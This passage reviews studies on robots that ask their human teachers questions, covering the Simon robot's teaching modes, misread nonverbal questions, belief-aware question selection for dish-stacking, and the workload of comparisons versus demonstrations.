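For a comparison of passive and active teaching, the best evidence comes from Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz (2010), in *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners*. Twenty-four people taught Simon concepts such as HOUSE, the pink triangle above a square that Cakmak and Thomaz used again in 2011. The teacher placed two paper shapes on a table and told Simon whether they made a house. The teacher could also test Simon by asking it to classify an arrangement. Each person taught one concept in each of four modes:

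| Mode | When Simon asked for a particular arrangement |
|---|---|
| Passive | Never |
| Constant | After every example the teacher labelled |
| Occasional | After an example that taught it nothing, or once over 80 per cent of possible arrangements would teach it nothing |
| By permission | When the teacher asked whether it had any questions |

Teachers could ignore any question, and they stopped when they thought Simon had learned the concept or was no longer making progress.

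In the passive mode, only six of the 24 people taught the exact concept. When Simon asked questions, its final accuracy was significantly higher, more people taught the exact concept, and Simon needed fewer labelled examples to learn it. The three question modes did not differ significantly. People had trouble remembering which kinds of the 552 possible arrangements they had already covered, and Simon's questions spared them much of that work. Several people said that Simon suggested combinations they had forgotten or never considered.

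The questions did not save a significant amount of time, because people misjudged Simon's progress. In the passive mode, they overestimated how much Simon knew, so many stopped too early. With questions, their estimates were closer to the truth but too low, so they kept teaching after Simon had learned the concept. They gave about the same number of useless examples in every mode.

Still, in the same amount of time, people trained Simon better when it asked questions. Three-quarters of the passive sessions ended before the robot had learned the exact concept, and continuing until it had would probably have taken longer.

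People also rated all three question modes as more enjoyable than the passive one, and the difference was significant for the mode in which Simon asked with the teacher's permission. One person called the passive mode "very dull". But constant questions significantly reduced people's sense of control. On a scale from 1 (the teacher had complete control) to 7 (Simon did), the constant mode averaged 4.5, and people felt more in control in every other mode. Some people liked not having to think, while others felt bombarded or reduced to a minor role.

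When asked to choose between the occasional and permission modes, two-thirds of people chose permission. The rest preferred occasional questions because they took less effort and made the exchange feel more balanced. The permission mode prevents interruptions, but the teacher has to remember to invite questions. Some people forgot, and Simon then learned as passively as before.

People answered the largest share of Simon's questions in the constant mode, although Cakmak and colleagues had expected them to answer a larger share when it asked less often. Simon could change only one shape at a time, so some of its questions taught it nothing and only set up later ones. These questions were more common in the other two modes, and they made up most of the questions that people declined in the occasional mode. Teachers apparently noticed when a question was a waste of their time, but pointless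 questions may also have made them less willing to answer useful ones.

The order of the modes weakens the comparison, because everyone began with the passive mode. They had already taught a whole concept before Simon asked anything, so practice may explain part of the improvement. Practice is less likely to explain the differences among the three question modes, because the researchers varied their order. Using the same concept for each mode every time also weakens the comparison, because people found some concepts more intuitive than others.

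As in the 2011 experiments, the participants knew the exact rule. A teacher without such a rule in mind may find it harder to judge when the robot has learned enough.

### When people misread the questions

A question helps only if the teacher recognises it as one. *Transparent Active Learning for Robots* (Chao, Cakmak and Thomaz) describes an earlier pilot with nine people in which the robot, Simon, could not speak. Simon requested a shape by pointing at the piece to replace, looking towards a group of shapes and lighting its ears in the colour it wanted. Five of the seven people who saw these signals did not understand them as questions. One interpretation was that red ears meant anger.

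Those five took an average of 32 minutes to teach four concepts. The two people whose robot asked nothing took 25 minutes, and the two who understood the signals took 20. Among the five, 30 per cent of examples taught Simon nothing, compared with 16 per cent for the two whose robot asked nothing. Chao and colleagues suspect that the confusing signals kept people from working through the shapes systematically. A misunderstood question might be worse than no question, though groups of two are far too small to settle this.

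Even the two people who understood Simon wanted more control over the lesson. One answered every question and taught all four concepts perfectly, but became sceptical and kept testing the robot after it stopped asking questions. The other thought he could choose better examples himself and sometimes wanted to "disobey".

### What a question suggests about the robot

A person can understand a robot's question and still draw the wrong conclusion about what the robot has learned. *Here's What I've Learned* (Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) describes a robot that puts away dishes. It already knows where to stack them but is unsure how high to carry them. To get a clear answer about height, it shows one movement that stays low and stacks the dishes, and another that stays too high to stack them. A person who sees this will probably think the robot is still unsure about stacking.

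Habibian and colleagues model this inference. They summarise the robot's knowledge as z, which lists the average value of each feature in the behaviour it has learned and how uncertain that value is. For a question Q, μ_Q and σ_Q are the average and the spread of the same features across the clips shown. The person is assumed to expect questions that resemble what the robot has learned:

$$P(Q \mid z) \propto \exp\left(-\lVert (\mu_Q, \sigma_Q) - z \rVert^2\right)$$

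Suppose the coffee robot knows that its owner wants a clearance of 0.8 from the laptop, on a scale from 0 to 1. It is unsure about the cup's height, which it puts at 0.5 with a spread of 0.3. It could ask either of these questions:

| Movement A | Movement B | What the owner may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Clearance 0.8, height 0.2 | Clearance 0.8, height 0.8 | It is unsure about height |
| Clearance 0.8, height 0.2 | Clearance 0.2, height 0.8 | It is unsure about both |

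Under the model, the owner would consider the upper question about 1.2 times as likely as the lower one to come from this robot. After three questions of each kind, the ratio would be 1.7. A robot that chooses by information gain alone ignores this difference, so Habibian and colleagues add a second term to its score:

$$\text{score} = \text{information gain} + \lambda \cdot b_H(z^*)$$

Here z* is what the robot has learned, b_H(z*) is how strongly the person would believe in z* after seeing the question, and λ sets how much that belief counts. As the robot learns more, it can get less information from further questions, and it increasingly asks questions that show the person what it knows.

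The researchers tested how this affected when people chose to stop. Ten people answered a real robot arm's questions about stacking dishes, and they could stop and put the robot to work at any time, up to a limit of 12 questions. The robot had usually learned what they wanted after two to four questions. When it chose questions only for information, people never felt confident enough to stop and answered all 12, but when it used the combined score, they typically stopped after about six.

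So people answered three to six times as many questions as the robot needed. A selection method that cuts the number of necessary questions from eight to four doesn't reduce the teacher's work if the teacher still answers 12.

In a sorting task with the same people, the researchers secretly prevented the robot from learning which cup to pick up. After seeing the purely informative questions, people were unsure whether the robot had learned any of their preferences, including the two it had learned. After seeing questions chosen with the combined score, they correctly identified the cup as the problem.

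The extra term did not noticeably slow learning. In a separate study with ten other people and eight questions per task, participants gave the final behaviour similar ratings under both methods but found the combined questions significantly easier to answer. Some were still confused when one movement had the right height and the other stacked the dishes correctly, because they didn't know which feature the question was about.

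Both studies were small, and the robot had no other way to report its progress during the questions. It could show the movement it currently plans to make, or end the session itself, as DemPref does when no question seems worth asking. Ending the session might not reassure the teacher, though, as Chao and colleagues' sceptical participant shows.

### Do chosen questions feel better than random ones?

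People found comparisons chosen by information gain easier than those chosen by volume removal, but that doesn't show whether chosen questions are more pleasant to answer than random ones. Hirota, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback*. Instead of comparing movements, the person watches one and types how it should change, for example "move farther from the stove".

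Ten people gave 20 such answers about movements the robot chose for their expected information, and another 20 about random ones. The task was to pick up a spoon without touching a pan. Average survey scores were 8.31 per cent higher when the robot chose the questions. People also rated the learned behaviour higher, but that difference was not statistically significant.

This is weak evidence that choosing questions reduces the teacher's burden. The survey's scored questions covered how quickly the robot seemed to adapt, whether people noticed it learning, and how its learning affected their experience and trust, but not effort. The robot also had only 32 movements to choose from. If neither method repeated a movement, at least eight of the 20 must have appeared in both conditions, which would have made any difference hard to detect.

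An earlier study in the same paper shows that a faster method can be less convenient. Ten other people used typed suggestions and ordinary comparisons, both about randomly selected movements. Typed suggestions took 11.3 per cent less time per question, including the typing, because people watched one movement instead of two. Nine people were satisfied with the time efficiency of typed suggestions, compared with one for comparisons. But eight people found comparisons convenient, compared with six for typed suggestions.

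Better questions don't necessarily feel easier to answer. In Merker and colleagues' study, the rebuilt belief improved learning but did not significantly change workload (p = 0.985), whereas the explanations lowered it. The explanations also helped people understand the purpose of the questions, but did not make them feel significantly more able to express what the robot needed to learn.

### Which costs do questions remove?

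Comparisons clearly remove the physical work of moving an arm, but it is much less certain that they reduce mental work. When Merker and colleagues excluded physical demand from the workload scores, the scores were 20.1 for comparisons and 22.7 for hand guidance, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Each group had only 12 people, so the study could also have missed a real difference.

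Both groups responded to requests, so even this comparison concerns the form of feedback. The hand-guidance ratings came from an earlier study by the same team, *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026). The researchers suggested that workload was low in that study because nobody was under time pressure. Longer or harder sessions might reveal a difference that these short ones did not.

With active questions, teachers also don't have to invent examples or remember which ones they have given, because the robot does that work. But they may have to wait while it calculates, and they then have to watch the options and judge differences they might never have thought about. This may help explain why people did not rate DemPref significantly easier to use than demonstrations.

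The robot's questions only partly relieve the teacher of keeping track of what it knows. They reveal gaps, but they can also make a well-trained robot look ignorant and prolong the session. Loss of control is easier to avoid, since the robot can wait for permission to ask. None of these studies measured how much interruptions burden teachers in everyday life, because the participants had set aside time to teach.

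Feedback that a system collects by observation seems to spare the teacher nearly all of this effort, although chatbot users may give up some privacy. Teachers who volunteer feedback can choose when to give it, but somebody still has to notice the robot's mistakes.

The least demanding method therefore depends on the teacher as well as the task. An owner who can move the arm easily and knows which route they want may spend less effort on one demonstration than on 15 comparisons. Someone who can't lift the arm, or who only recognises a good route when they see it, may find the comparisons worth the extra time.
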